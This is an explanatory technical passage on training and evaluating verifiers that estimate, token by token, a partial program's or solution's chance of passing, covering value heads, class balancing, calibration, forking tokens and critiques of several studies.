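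Yu, Mangal and colleagues also used the security scores to choose among ordinary LiveCodeBench solutions. With a 32-billion-parameter generator, the program chosen by security score passed its tests on 55.2% of problems, compared with 53.2% when the choice was based on either a general-purpose process reward model or the generator's own probabilities. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, the security scores reached 41.5%, compared with 43.4% for the general-purpose model and 40.5% for the probabilities. Code without visible security flaws may be somewhat better overall, but training a verifier on security labels gives it no direct information about whether a program solves the problem.

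## Training a model to give a probability at every token

A verifier has to score prefixes that were not labelled in its training set. To generalise to them, it must be able to read code and prose. Most researchers therefore start from a language model, which already has that ability, and change how it produces its output.

### The value head

As a language model reads a text, it computes a list of a few thousand numbers at each token. This list, the hidden state, summarises the text up to that point. The model's last layer turns the hidden state into one number for each token in the vocabulary, and these numbers become the probabilities of the next token. Groeneveld and colleagues took two of Microsoft's Phi-4 models, one with 3.8 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, and replaced this layer with one that has a single output:

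z = w · h + c

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, and training sets the weights w and the constant c. The second line is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the score is a probability, z is the logarithm of the odds. At a probability of 0.8, the odds of passing are 4 to 1, so z is log 4, or about 1.39. At 0.2, z is about −1.39, and at 0.5, z is 0.

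Phi-4 is a decoder-only model, so the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. When the model is used as a verifier, the score at the 50th token of a finished program is therefore the same as if the generator had stopped there. One forward pass through a 300-token program gives 300 forecasts, one at each token.

Groeneveld and colleagues trained the new output and what they describe as the last 12 layers of each model in two passes through the data. They left the rest of each network as Microsoft had trained it, so much of the verifier's ability to process code comes from its earlier training as a generator.

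Cobbe and colleagues kept the next-token layer in their mathematics verifier. They reserved one special token in the vocabulary and used its logit, shifted and scaled by two learned parameters, as the score. The model could therefore keep learning to predict text while it learned to judge solutions, and it judged better when trained on both tasks. Starting from the generator's weights also helped slightly. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a model familiar with the generator's way of writing can score its solutions better.

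Training can exclude some tokens from the loss, the measure of error that it reduces. The sample code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* excludes the tokens of the problem statement by giving them a dummy label of −100. In *KARL* (2026), researchers at Databricks train a value model for agents that search through documents, and exclude everything the agent did not write, including the search results. A value model for coding agents could likewise exclude error messages and test output.

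### Why pass/fail labels produce probabilities

The usual loss for such a model is binary cross-entropy. At a token with score p, the loss is −log p if the program passes and −log(1 − p) if it fails. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the program passes and 2.30 if it fails, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Suppose that a fraction q of the completions of some prefix pass. The average loss at that prefix is

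−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The derivative of the expected cross-entropy loss with respect to the model's score p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), where q is the success probability. It is zero only at p = q, so the best score is the success probability, as in the squared-error argument by Yu and colleagues.

During training, the score p moves toward the fraction of completions that pass. The derivative of the loss with respect to z is p minus the label, so each passing program pushes z up with a strength of 1 − p and each failing program pushes it down with a strength of p. Suppose the plan to sort the list and then use two pointers has ten completions, of which eight pass. At a score of 0.5, the upward pushes total 4 and the downward pushes total 1, so the score rises. At 0.8, eight upward pushes of 0.2 and two downward pushes of 0.8 both total 1.6, so the score stops moving.

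Squared error and cross-entropy have their minimum in the same place, but their gradients differ. If a sigmoid model gives a score of 0.01 to a program that passes, the gradient with respect to the logit z has a magnitude of 0.99 under cross-entropy and only 0.02 under squared error. In principle, this makes squared error slow to correct confident mistakes, but Cobbe and colleagues tried both losses on school mathematics and found a negligible difference.

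In practice, as with squared error, the network averages outcomes over prefixes that it represents similarly. Its probabilities can be well calibrated and still give very little information about whether a particular program will pass.

### Value-Guided Search: correct, incorrect or unfinished

An attempt can also fail by reaching the token limit before it is finished. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies competition mathematics, using models that reason for thousands of tokens before answering. As many as half of the smallest generator's attempts reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, often without an answer. The value model therefore has three outputs, for correct, incorrect and unfinished solutions. A softmax, which extends the sigmoid to several classes, turns these outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability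 of "correct" is the value of the prefix.

In theory, merging "incorrect" and "unfinished" into one class would not change the ideal probability of "correct". Keeping them separate may still help a network learn, because a solution that goes round in circles looks different from one with a wrong step. Wang and colleagues varied many settings of their search but always used three classes, so the size of any benefit is unknown. *KARL* later used the same approach with two classes and a sigmoid. For code, the test software could supply further classes, such as wrong output, crashes and timeouts.

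To build the training data, Wang and colleagues collected 14 solutions to each of about 45,000 problems from four models of different sizes. They cut each solution at four random points and had the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, write one completion from each cut. This produced 56 labelled completions per problem and about 2.5 million in total, after they removed the roughly 10% of problems on which every completion failed. The loss covers only the tokens after the cut. The value model's inputs include openings written by stronger models, but its target is always the chance that the 1.5-billion-parameter model will succeed. This method takes little computation per solution compared with sampling many completions at every step, and it doesn't require defining a step.

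The formula Wang and colleagues give for placing cuts does the opposite of what they intended, which matters to anyone adapting this recipe to code. They wanted more cuts near the beginning of a solution, where forecasting is harder. But the formula makes the chance of a cut at token i proportional to the square root of i, which would put about 65% of the cuts in the second half.

The loss averages first over the tokens of each completion and then over completions, so each token of a long completion has less weight. Suppose half the completions of a prefix succeed after 4,000 tokens and the other half run on for 12,000 tokens without an answer. At the prefix they share, each success then has three times the weight of each failure, and the score that minimizes the loss is 0.75 instead of 0.5. Wang and colleagues state that the ideal value equals the expected reward, but with this weighting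 that is exact only if length and outcome are unrelated. The code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* avoids this problem by giving all tokens equal weight, so each completion counts once at every prefix it passes through.

### Generative verifiers

A verifier can also keep the next-token layer and give its verdict as text. Uesato and colleagues did this in 2022 with the words "correct" and "incorrect". In FunPRM, the verifier that scores programs function by function, Zhang and colleagues instruct a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer "+" if the code is correct so far and "-" if it isn't. The score comes from the probabilities of the two answers:

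r = p(+) / (p(+) + p(−)).

The division is necessary because the model also gives some probability to other tokens. If "+" has a probability of 0.54 and "-" has 0.18, the remaining 0.28 is excluded and the score is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.18) = 0.75.

This is closer to a value head than it looks. A language model's token probabilities are proportional to e^z, where each token has its own z, so the formula above is the same as

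r = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₊ − z₋))).

z₊, z₋ and their difference are all weighted sums of the hidden state. A generative verifier therefore also has a value head, whose weights are the "+" weights minus the "-" weights in the existing output layer. A new value head usually starts with random weights and produces meaningless scores until training improves them, whereas the generative verifier's initial scores reflect the associations the model has already learned with a positive or negative answer.

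A generative verifier has the disadvantage of needing a place for its answer after every prefix it scores, while a value head gives a score at every token in a single pass. This hardly matters when scoring a handful of functions per program, but it would matter when scoring at each of several hundred tokens.

There is little evidence on whether a classification head or a generative model is more accurate for code. In FunPRM's main experiment, the baseline outcome model, which has a classification head, solved only one problem fewer than the version of FunPRM without the function-style prompt, which is in effect a generative outcome model.

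### The difficulty shortcut

Any information that helps predict the result can lower the loss, and some of the easiest to find is in the problem statement. Groeneveld and colleagues describe a problem on which 4 of 36 attempts pass. A verifier that gives a probability of 4/36, or 0.11, at every token of every attempt has an average loss of 0.35, about half the 0.69 it would have if it always gave 0.5. If it has to give a pass-or-fail prediction, it predicts "fail" every time and is right on 32 of the 36 attempts. It could make these predictions from the length or formatting of the problem statement, without using the code.

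Estimating whether a partial program will pass involves two signals. The between-problem signal indicates which problems the generator tends to solve, and the within-problem signal indicates which of several attempts at one problem will pass. The between-problem signal belongs in the estimate, because before the generator has written anything, the correct probability is the problem's pass rate. But it gives every attempt at a problem the same score, so it can't help choose among them.

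The sizes of Groeneveld and colleagues' two training sets show how strong the shortcut could be. The original set has 66,924 attempts, 36 for each of 1,859 problems. Fewer than half of the 3,984 training problems therefore seem to have contributed, presumably because Phi-4-mini never solved the others. In a second set, they repeated attempts until every problem had equal numbers of passes and failures, which brought the total to 110,016. Half of that, 55,008, is the number of original attempts that had the more common outcome for their problem. Someone who knew only each problem's more common outcome could therefore predict 82% of the original attempts correctly. A verifier can't look up that outcome for a new problem, but it can gain some of this accuracy to the extent that it can guess the problem's difficulty from the statement.

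### What balancing does to the score

Groeneveld and colleagues built the second set to remove the shortcut. Half of the examples for every problem pass, so the problem statement alone no longer predicts whether an attempt will pass. If a problem has 4 passing attempts and 32 failing ones, for example, each passing attempt appears eight times.

The repetition also changes what the score means. Let b be the problem's pass rate and q the true success probability of a prefix. If passes are the rarer outcome, each one counts (1 − b)/b times as much as a failure. The best score for the prefix is the weighted share of passes:

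s = q(1 − b)/b / (q(1 − b)/b + 1 − q).

In terms of odds, this becomes

s/(1 − s) = q/(1 − q) × (1 − b)/b.

If failures are rarer, repeating them gives the same formula. For the problem with 4 passes in 36, the factor is 8. A prefix with a true success probability of 0.20 has odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 2, which is a score of about 0.67. A prefix with the problem's average chance of success, q = b, always gets 0.5. The balanced score measures how promising an attempt is compared with other attempts at the same problem.

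| Pass rate of the problem | Factor on the odds | Score when the true probability is 0.20 | True probability when the score is 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/36 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.08 | 0.86 |

Within a problem, a higher probability still means a higher score, so best-of-N can use the balanced score directly. A rule such as "stop if the chance of success is below 0.2" can't, because a score of 0.67 can mean a probability of 0.20 or 0.86, depending on the problem. The score can also rank attempts at different problems in the wrong order. An attempt with a 70% chance on the easiest problem in the table scores 0.44, while one with a 20% chance on the hardest scores 0.67.

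Statisticians have long known about this effect. *Shift Happens* (2021) classifies it as a prior probability shift, in which the class proportions change but the examples within each class do not, and corrects for it with Bayes' theorem. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) uses the same factor and calls it the over-sampling ratio, which is the ratio of rare to common outcomes in the training set, here 1, divided by their natural ratio, here 4/32.

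The formula roughly matches the results of a medical study. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant. The tumours were malignant in 518 of the 2,695 patients in their training set. By the formula, balancing the classes should multiply the odds by 2,177/518, or 4.2, which adds 1.44 to the log-odds. With three methods of balancing, they had to lower the log-odds by between 1.32 and 1.50 to make the predictions right on average. Without balancing, the log-odds were off by about 0.05. Balancing did not improve the AUC, which stayed at 0.79 to 0.80. It caught more of the malignant tumours but raised more false alarms, and lowering the threshold for a positive prediction from 0.5 to 0.19 had a similar effect.

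Van den Goorbergh and colleagues conclude that class imbalance is not a problem in itself. This applies only partly to code verifiers. They balanced the data set as a whole, which multiplies all odds by the same number, so subtracting one constant from the log-odds corrects the scores. Balancing each problem separately requires a different constant for each, and b is unknown for a new problem. Separate balancing also deliberately removes a source of information, in the hope that the network will learn more from the code.

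*Sampling Bias Correction for Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) gives a formula for cases in which the sampling ratio depends on the input. Here, one would add log((1 − b)/b) to z during training, when b is known, and leave it out afterwards, so that z alone would be the true log-odds. But to get z right, the network would again have to infer the difficulty of the problem, which balancing was meant to prevent. No training method can avoid this, because a success probability depends on how hard the problem is.

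Another way to isolate the within-problem signal is to train on pairs. Wang and colleagues did this for comparison with their value model, pairing a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem and minimising

−log sigmoid(f(correct) − f(incorrect)),

where f is the model's score. If the difficulty of the problem adds the same amount to both scores, it cancels out. The best possible f equals the balanced log-odds plus an arbitrary constant for each problem, so pairing and balancing aim for the same ranking of attempts. The pairwise model was somewhat less useful than the value model for weighting votes among finished solutions, but it had learned from only about 122,000 pairs, and the value model from 2.5 million completions.

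### Accuracy on finished programs

Groeneveld and colleagues trained each of their two models twice, once on the unbalanced data and once on the balanced data, and tested the four resulting verifiers on both kinds of test data. A score above 0.5 at the end of a program counts as a prediction that the program will pass.

| Verifier | Training data | Accuracy on unbalanced test data (%) | Accuracy on balanced test data (%) |
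|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, 14B | balanced | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| Phi-4, 14B | unbalanced | 71.7 | 60.5 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | balanced | 64.0 | 55.3 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | unbalanced | 66.0 | 51.9 |
| Always predicting failure | none | about 55 | 50 |

About 45% of the attempts in the unbalanced test data pass, so always predicting failure is right about 55% of the time. The best verifier improves on this by about 19 points. On the balanced data, where knowing the problem doesn't help, its lead over guessing shrinks to about 16 points, and the best 3.8B verifier is only 5 points ahead. Even though the verifiers were given complete programs, the 14B verifier misclassified about a third of the balanced test data.

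The larger model is clearly better. On mathematics, Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier works well even with a much larger generator, and suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics. Groeneveld and colleagues always used Phi-4-mini as the generator, and a verifier of the same size was barely better than chance on the balanced data. They also conclude that their models are effective even compared with far larger commercial systems such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, but nothing in the paper supports this comparison because it reports no results for either system.

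The effect of balanced training is harder to judge. On the unbalanced test data, it raised the 14B verifier's accuracy by 2.1 points and lowered the 3.8B verifier's by 2.0. These differences may be due to chance, because the test set has at most 465 problems and attempts at the same problem share long openings. On the balanced test data, balanced training improved both verifiers, by 5.3 and 3.4 points.

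The threshold of 0.5 puts the 3.8B verifier with unbalanced training at a disadvantage, so its result of 51.9% doesn't show that it learned only the difficulty of problems. If it raised its score from 0.11 to 0.40 for an unusually good attempt at the problem with 4 passes in 36, that would be strong evidence in favour of the attempt, but it would still count as a prediction of failure. When the task was to pick one of three programs, which depends only on the ranking, this verifier did slightly better than its counterpart with balanced training. Some of the apparent benefit of balancing may therefore come from moving scores to the correct side of 0.5, much as in the medical study.

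Balancing doesn't seem to have removed the influence of difficulty entirely. The 14B verifier with balanced training recognised 72.5% of passing programs in the unbalanced test data but only 61.4% in the balanced data, which give more weight to passing programs on hard problems. The verifier may still have been using difficulty as a clue, or correct solutions to hard problems may be harder to recognise. Repeating the same four programs eight times also gives the network no new examples of correct solutions. The AUC among attempts at the same problem would be a better measure because it depends on neither the threshold nor the pass rate, but Groeneveld and colleagues do not report it.

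## How the estimate changes as the program is written

A verifier that scores every token produces a curve of estimates for each attempt. If the curve rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the program passes its tests, the verifier may have gradually detected that the code was good, depending on how the true probability of success changed during the attempt.

### The path of an ideal estimate

The success probability v of a prefix is the probability-weighted average of its possible next values, and after the last token it is 0 or 1. This makes v a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. An ideal estimate therefore has no predictable trend. If a verifier's average score across all attempts is higher at token 200 than at token 100, its scores are on average too low at token 100, too high at token 200, or both.

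The averaging property also limits how much the estimate can move. If p is the value at the prompt, the squared changes over a whole attempt add up to p(1 − p) on average. In the example with the two plans, p is 0.5 and the total is 0.25. The choice of plan moves v up or down by 0.3, which accounts for 0.09. The other 0.16 comes later, as the code determines whether the chosen plan works. Even a perfect verifier can resolve only 36% of the initial uncertainty by reading the plan.

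Looking only at attempts that pass changes the picture. A prefix with v = 0.8 leads to four times as many passes as an equally common prefix with v = 0.2, so high values are over-represented among the passing attempts. At any given token, their average is

E[v²] / p = p + Var(v) / p,

where Var(v) is the variance of v over all attempts at that token. After the plan, Var(v) is 0.09 and the average is 0.5 + 0.09/0.5 = 0.68. Counting gives the same result: 80% of the passing attempts used the sorting plan, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. For failing attempts the average is p − Var(v)/(1 − p), or 0.32.

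Var(v) never decreases as the text gets longer. It rises from 0 at the prompt to p(1 − p) at the end, so the average v over passing attempts rises from p to 1. In a single attempt, v can still fall. A fifth of the passing attempts in the example use the unsound plan, and their v falls from 0.5 to 0.2 before it reaches 1.

We should therefore expect a rising curve whenever we pick a correct program, so the rise doesn't by itself show that the verifier has skill. A verifier that added a little to its score with every token, whatever the token was, would also produce a rising curve. Comparing the average scores of passing and failing attempts at the same token is more informative. For an ideal estimate, the gap between these averages is Var(v)/(p(1 − p)), which is 0.36 after the plan, the same 36% as before.

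The attempts must also be at the same problem. Suppose the generator solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Before the generator writes any code, an estimate based on the problem statement already averages 0.82 on attempts that will pass and 0.18 on attempts that will fail.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, a method for training models to solve mathematics problems, describe the movement token by token. By Bayes' theorem, a new token changes the log-odds of success by

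log [ p(token | prefix, success) / p(token | prefix, failure) ].

The same holds for a whole sentence. The sorting plan begins 80% of the successful programs and 20% of the failures, a ratio of 4, so it raises the odds of success from 1 to 4 and v from 0.5 to 0.8. A token that is equally common in successes and failures does not change v. Most tokens in a program are probably close to equally common in both, so an ideal curve of v would be nearly flat except for a few larger changes.

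### Accuracy by share of tokens seen

Groeneveld and colleagues tested how early in an attempt their verifiers become useful. They cut the test attempts at different percentages of their tokens, had the 14B verifiers score the truncated attempts, and plotted the accuracy for balanced and unbalanced training and test data. The verifiers needed at least 50% of the tokens to do better than random guessing.

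On balance, the text suggests that the 50% is a share of the whole attempt, including the plan, though it isn't explicit. Groeneveld and colleagues describe the measurement in terms of "partial code" and tokens "from the first code line", which suggests that the axis leaves out the plan. But the figure's caption refers to percentiles of the rollout, their word for an attempt, and they later give the threshold as about 50% of "the token generation process". They also suspect that the delay arises because the verifier can catch errors in code but can't fix reasoning that has already gone wrong, which would explain little if the axis began after the reasoning.

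In the paper's sample attempt, about 200 words of planning come before 13 lines of code, and the attempt's halfway point falls in the plan's last paragraph. If the axis covers the whole attempt and this sample is typical, the verifiers start to beat guessing at about the time the code begins. If the axis covers only the code, they don't beat guessing until they have the whole plan and half the program.

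A percentage of the final length is an awkward measure for a verifier meant to work during generation, because the final length is unknown until the attempt ends. The percentage can also leak information about the result. Suppose passing attempts usually take 200 tokens and failing ones 400. At the 50% cut, the verifier sees 100 tokens of a passing attempt and 200 of a failing one, so it can predict the outcome from length alone. Cutting after a fixed number of tokens, or at the end of the plan, avoids this.

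Groeneveld and colleagues also plot the 14B verifier's score along one correct attempt. The score goes through what they call a warming-up stage for about the first 100 tokens, then rises roughly in line with an estimate of the true value. They attribute the warm-up to the prompt, which asks for a discussion of the problem before any code. The true-value estimate is rough because each point uses only six completions. Both lines would also be expected to rise on a correct attempt, so their agreement is weak evidence that the verifier follows the details. A plot of a failed attempt at the same problem would have been a better test.

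### Identical openings with different outcomes

A verifier may have low accuracy early in an attempt because the outcome is still open, because it overlooks evidence already in the text, or because the test data make it impossible to tell the attempts apart. The branching design of Groeneveld and colleagues has this last effect.

Before the first of the six branching points, all 36 attempts at a problem consist of the same tokens. A verifier that uses only the tokens written so far must give them all the same score, so it predicts "pass" for all or "fail" for all. Exactly half of the attempts at each problem in the balanced test data pass, so any such verifier is 50% accurate at this stage, even if it outputs the true success probability of every prefix.

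The limit on accuracy rises as the attempts separate. After the first branching point, six attempts have separated from the rest and 30 are still identical. The table assumes that half of the attempts that are still identical will pass. The third column gives the accuracy of an oracle that knows whether each separated attempt passes. The last column assumes that the verifier judges separated attempts with 65.8% accuracy, which is what the best verifier achieved on complete programs in the balanced data.

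| Branching points passed | Attempts still identical | Accuracy with an oracle (%) | Accuracy with a realistic verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 30 | 58 | 53 |
| 2 | 24 | 67 | 55 |
| 3 | 18 | 75 | 58 |
| 4 | 12 | 83 | 61 |
| 5 | 6 | 92 | 63 |
| 6 | 0 | 100 | 66 |

A verifier that had already reached its full ability would score 58% with half of the branching points still ahead. A reader of the plot could easily mistake that score for a sign that the verifier has barely begun to interpret the program. How much of the delay this effect explains depends on where the branching points lie, which Groeneveld and colleagues do not report. The effect explains little of the delay if most branching points fall in the plan and the plot's axis covers only the code.

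Cutting each attempt at a percentage of its length weakens the limit slightly. Attempts of different lengths stop at different places in the text they share, so their scores can differ, but only in ways that reflect length.

The unbalanced test data are more revealing, because identical openings do not force accuracy down to 50% there. A verifier that could guess each problem's more common outcome from its statement would score above 50% without reading any attempt. Groeneveld and colleagues do not say whether their 50% threshold applies to both kinds of test data. If it does, their verifiers learned surprisingly little from the statements of new problems, and the difficulty shortcut that they built the balanced set to prevent would be weak in practice, at least early in an attempt.

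Independent attempts would remove the problem, since they usually diverge after a few words. They are a poor match for a search whose branches start from the same text, but the verifier in such a search only has to compare branches after they split.

### Open outcomes and missed evidence

A complete plan doesn't always determine whether the program will pass, because the code may not follow it. In the sample attempt, the task is to find three positions in a list, in order, such that the middle number is larger than the other two. The plan is to look for such a triple only when a number is the largest so far, which would miss 1, 5, 2 in the list 6, 1, 5, 2, 3, 4. But the code that follows checks every position and is correct. A verifier that predicted failure after reading the plan would have been wrong, even though the prediction was reasonable at that point.

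In other cases, the text already shows how the attempt will probably end, but the verifier's estimate doesn't reflect it. You can't tell these two situations apart by accuracy. A verifier that gives 0.5 after both plans in the two-plan example has 50% accuracy, and so does a perfect verifier on prefixes whose true success probability is 0.5.

Fresh completions can tell them apart. One would take independent attempts, cut each after a fixed number of tokens, sample new completions from the cut and count how many pass. If nearly all the fractions at a problem are close together, the text so far has decided little. If the fractions vary widely and the scores don't vary with them, the verifier is missing evidence. For a score s and a test result J of 0 or 1, the squared error splits into two parts:

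average of (s − J)² = average of (s − v)² + average of v(1 − v).

The second-to-last term is the verifier's own error, and the last term is the uncertainty that remains for any verifier. If the verifier gives a score of 0.5 after each plan, the total is 0.25, of which 0.09 is the verifier's error and 0.16 is unavoidable.

Estimating how accurate a perfect verifier could be takes more than six completions per prefix. Suppose every prefix in the test set has v = 0.5, so that a perfect verifier would be right 50% of the time. Six completions will often split four to two or five to one by chance, and taking those fractions at face value would put the verifier's accuracy at 66%. With 32 completions, the standard error of each fraction is at most 0.09. For 465 test problems with five cuts each, that comes to 74,400 completions, less than half the number needed for 36 attempts at each of the 4,449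 problems in the full data set.

### Forking tokens

If most tokens leave v nearly unchanged, most of the change in v must come from a few tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for "forking tokens", single tokens after which the likely outcome shifts sharply. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question by taking the most likely token at each step. At every position in the response, they then tried up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 completions after each and recorded the final answers. They weighted the results by the tokens' probabilities to get the distribution of answers at that position, and used a statistical model to search for abrupt changes in the sequence of distributions. This took about a million tokens per question, so they tested only 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

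In one case, the model was asked which actress was born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens of the response, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. The 34th token was "Mia", and from then on nearly all completions ended with Mia Sara. If the model had sampled "Robin" instead, the distribution would have moved sharply toward Robin Tunney. Before that token, the success probability is an average over both continuations. An ideal estimate stays at that average and then jumps when the token is chosen, so a verifier that does the same is not erratic.

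A fork can also come late. In a physics problem, the model had written an equation that works out to the correct answer, 8.9. When stating the result, it gave the digit 9 a probability of 54% and the digit 8 a probability of 29%, and it wrote 9.8. A step-by-step check would have found no errors before that point, even though the forecast was still uncertain. The choice of comparison operator in a program's last loop could have the same effect.

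The share of questions with at least one abrupt change was 63% for joining the last letters of several names, 43% for multiple-choice exam questions, 27% for school mathematics and 0% for tracking a coin through a series of flips. None of the tasks involved writing code, and Bigelow and colleagues tracked which answer the model would give rather than whether it would be correct. A switch from one wrong answer to another counts as a fork but leaves v at 0. Likewise, the choice between two sound algorithms can change every later line of a program without changing its chance of passing.

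Uncertainty about the next token does not reliably identify forks, where the choice of token changes the result. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model undecided between "company" and "company's", a choice that hardly affects what follows. Its method uses uncertainty only to pick candidates, then swaps in another token and samples completions to see whether the result changes. Groeneveld and colleagues did not check their branching points this way.

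The point at which an outcome settles also varies between attempts. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, sampled completions from points along sixteen open models' solutions to mathematics and science problems. They recorded when one answer first reached 80% of the completions and stayed there to the end. About 64% of the variance in this point, measured as a share of the solution's length, was between solutions by the same model on the same benchmark, and the rest came from differences between models and benchmarks. If programs behave similarly, forecasts do not become possible at any fixed percentage of a program's length. An accuracy curve that rises gently after 50% could combine attempts that settle early with others that remain undecided almost to the last line.

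Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also sort solutions by whether the correct answer is the most common one along the way. In some failed solutions it never is. In others it is the most common at the start, or becomes so for a while, and then loses that position. A verifier's score should stay low throughout for a solution that never had much chance, but a high early score is correct for one that goes wrong late.

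### Whether scores follow the changes

A verifier can estimate v roughly correctly and still miss how it changes. In the TPPO study, Wang and colleagues tested for this in critics, the value models that estimate v while a generator is trained by reinforcement learning. They cut mathematics solutions at nine points, from 10% to 90% of their length, and sampled 128 completions from each point to measure the success rate. Then they checked whether the critic's score moved in the same direction as the success rate from one point to the next.

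A standard critic's score moved in the same direction as the measured success rate 50.3% of the time at the first training checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, which is no better than chance. In one example, after the generator falsely wrote that an equation had only one solution, the measured success rate fell by 0.99 but the critic's score rose by 0.04.

Some of this is measurement noise. With 128 completions at each point, the difference between two success rates has an error of up to 0.06, so even a perfect critic would often appear wrong when the true change is smaller than that. But the result hardly improved when Wang and colleagues left out the noisiest intervals. With the generator held fixed, a standard critic trained with cross-entropy correctly predicted the direction of change in 51.1% of the remaining intervals.

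The study's own critic produces a number at each token, adds it to a running total and converts the total to a probability, mirroring how evidence adds up in log-odds. In the same test it got 53.9% right. A standard critic could produce all the same curves, since any series of scores can be written as a running total. The small improvement must therefore come from what is easier for the network to learn. For coding tasks, the study reports only how well the trained generators performed, so it is unknown whether such critics follow changes in v any better in programs.

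### Calibration on partial solutions

*Know What You Don't Know* compares the scores of existing process reward models with success rates measured from fresh completions. The problems are all mathematical and come from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the harder AIME exams of 2024 and 2025. The table shows four of the twelve combinations of generator and benchmark, all scored by the same 7-billion-parameter verifier. The calibration error is the average gap between mean score and success rate across groups of prefixes with similar scores. The root mean squared error compares the score and success rate for each prefix.

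| Problems | Generator | Pass@1 (%) | Calibration error, before / after correction | Root mean squared error, before / after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 23 | 0.28 / 0.09 | 0.49 / 0.26 |
| MATH500 | Qwen-2.5-7B | 80 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.32 / 0.29 |
| AIME | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 0.24 / 0.004 | 0.44 / 0.05 |
| AIME | R1-Qwen-7B | 14 | 0.51 / 0.07 | 0.64 / 0.26 |

Nearly all of the error on AIME was overestimation. The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that overestimation is worst for weak generators and hard problems. The weakest generator has the largest calibration error on MATH500 but the smallest on AIME, where R1-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, has the largest. This may be because a very weak model's attempts at a hard problem look wrong, while a better model's failures look convincing.

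The correction retrains the verifier's output layer on success rates measured for 500 other problems, so that it predicts a middle value for v and a range, such as the 10% and 90% quantiles. This improves calibration a great deal, but the two kinds of error should be read together. Llama-3.2-1B solves almost no AIME problems, so a verifier that always predicted a success rate near zero would be almost perfectly calibrated. The error of 0.004 therefore doesn't show whether the verifier can tell attempts apart. In the other three rows, the corrected scores still differ from the measured success rate by more than 25 percentage points.

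Simpler corrections work less well. Temperature scaling divides all log-odds by one constant, and other standard methods also apply a single curve to all scores. This can correct scores that are too high overall, but a score of 0.7 may mean a good chance of passing with one generator or problem and a poor chance with another, and a single curve adjusts both in the same way. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) found something similar on the image-and-text problems that Li and colleagues used, with 16 completions per prefix. Three single-curve corrections did worse on most measures than the retrained output layer and the paper's own new method. Verifiers trained on data balanced problem by problem should be especially hard to correct with a single curve.

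These calibration results concern mathematics and visual reasoning, and *Know What You Don't Know* lists code generation as future work. For partial programs, the averaging property gives a first check that needs no extra completions. One would sample independent attempts and average a verifier's scores after 50, 100 and 200 tokens, scoring attempts that have already ended as 1 if they passed and 0 if they failed. For a verifier trained on unbalanced data, each average should equal the share of attempts that pass. A drift in the average would prove that the scores are miscalibrated somewhere, but a steady average could still hide errors that cancel out.

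## Why plans are hard to judge before the code exists

The verifiers trained by Groeneveld and colleagues had to process about half of an attempt before they could beat guessing, and in many attempts most of that half is a plan. For problems that call for a complete script, the prompt required the generator to discuss the problem, state the core idea and elaborate on it before writing code. For problems that call for a single function, the generator wrote the same three parts in the docstring, the comment at the top of the function. The prompt for these problems already contained the function's first line and the docstring's opening quotation marks, which greatly reduced malformed outputs.

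The second prompt makes the 50% result harder to interpret. A measurement that starts at the first line of code includes the plan in function problems, where the plan comes after that line, but not in script problems.

Groeneveld and colleagues suspect that the verifier can catch errors in code but can't correct itself once the reasoning has gone wrong. Taken literally, this doesn't explain the delay, because the verifier only has to lower its score when the reasoning goes wrong. A more plausible version is that the verifier fails to recognise mistakes in prose. They ran no experiment on this, and the plan may instead leave open whether the code will pass. Better training on plans could help a verifier that misses mistakes, but if the plan doesn't settle the result, the only remedy is to wait for some code.

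### A flawed plan and a correct program

The sample attempt described earlier shows that a program can differ from its plan. The task is to find three positions in a list, in order, with the largest of the three numbers in the middle. The plan is to check only numbers that are the largest so far, but the code compares every number with its two neighbours.

The code is correct. If a valid triple exists, the largest number in the list between the triple's first and last positions, inclusive, can't be at either end, because the triple's middle number is larger than both ends. It therefore has a smaller neighbour on each side, and the code will find it or an earlier number that also has smaller neighbours on both sides.

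The flaw in the plan is easy to miss. Followed literally, the plan fails on only two of the 24 orderings of four numbers (4, 1, 3, 2 and 4, 2, 3, 1), and it gives valid answers to all three examples in the problem statement. A verifier would have to work through a case like 4, 1, 3, 2 to find the flaw, and then guess whether the generator's code would include it.

### What plans leave out

The opposite also happens. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of how reasoning before writing code affects the result, includes two attempts by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at the same scheduling problem. Each task has a start time and a duration, and when several tasks are waiting, the shortest goes first. The two prompts differed only in small details of the text, such as irregular capital letters, but the model produced different plans.

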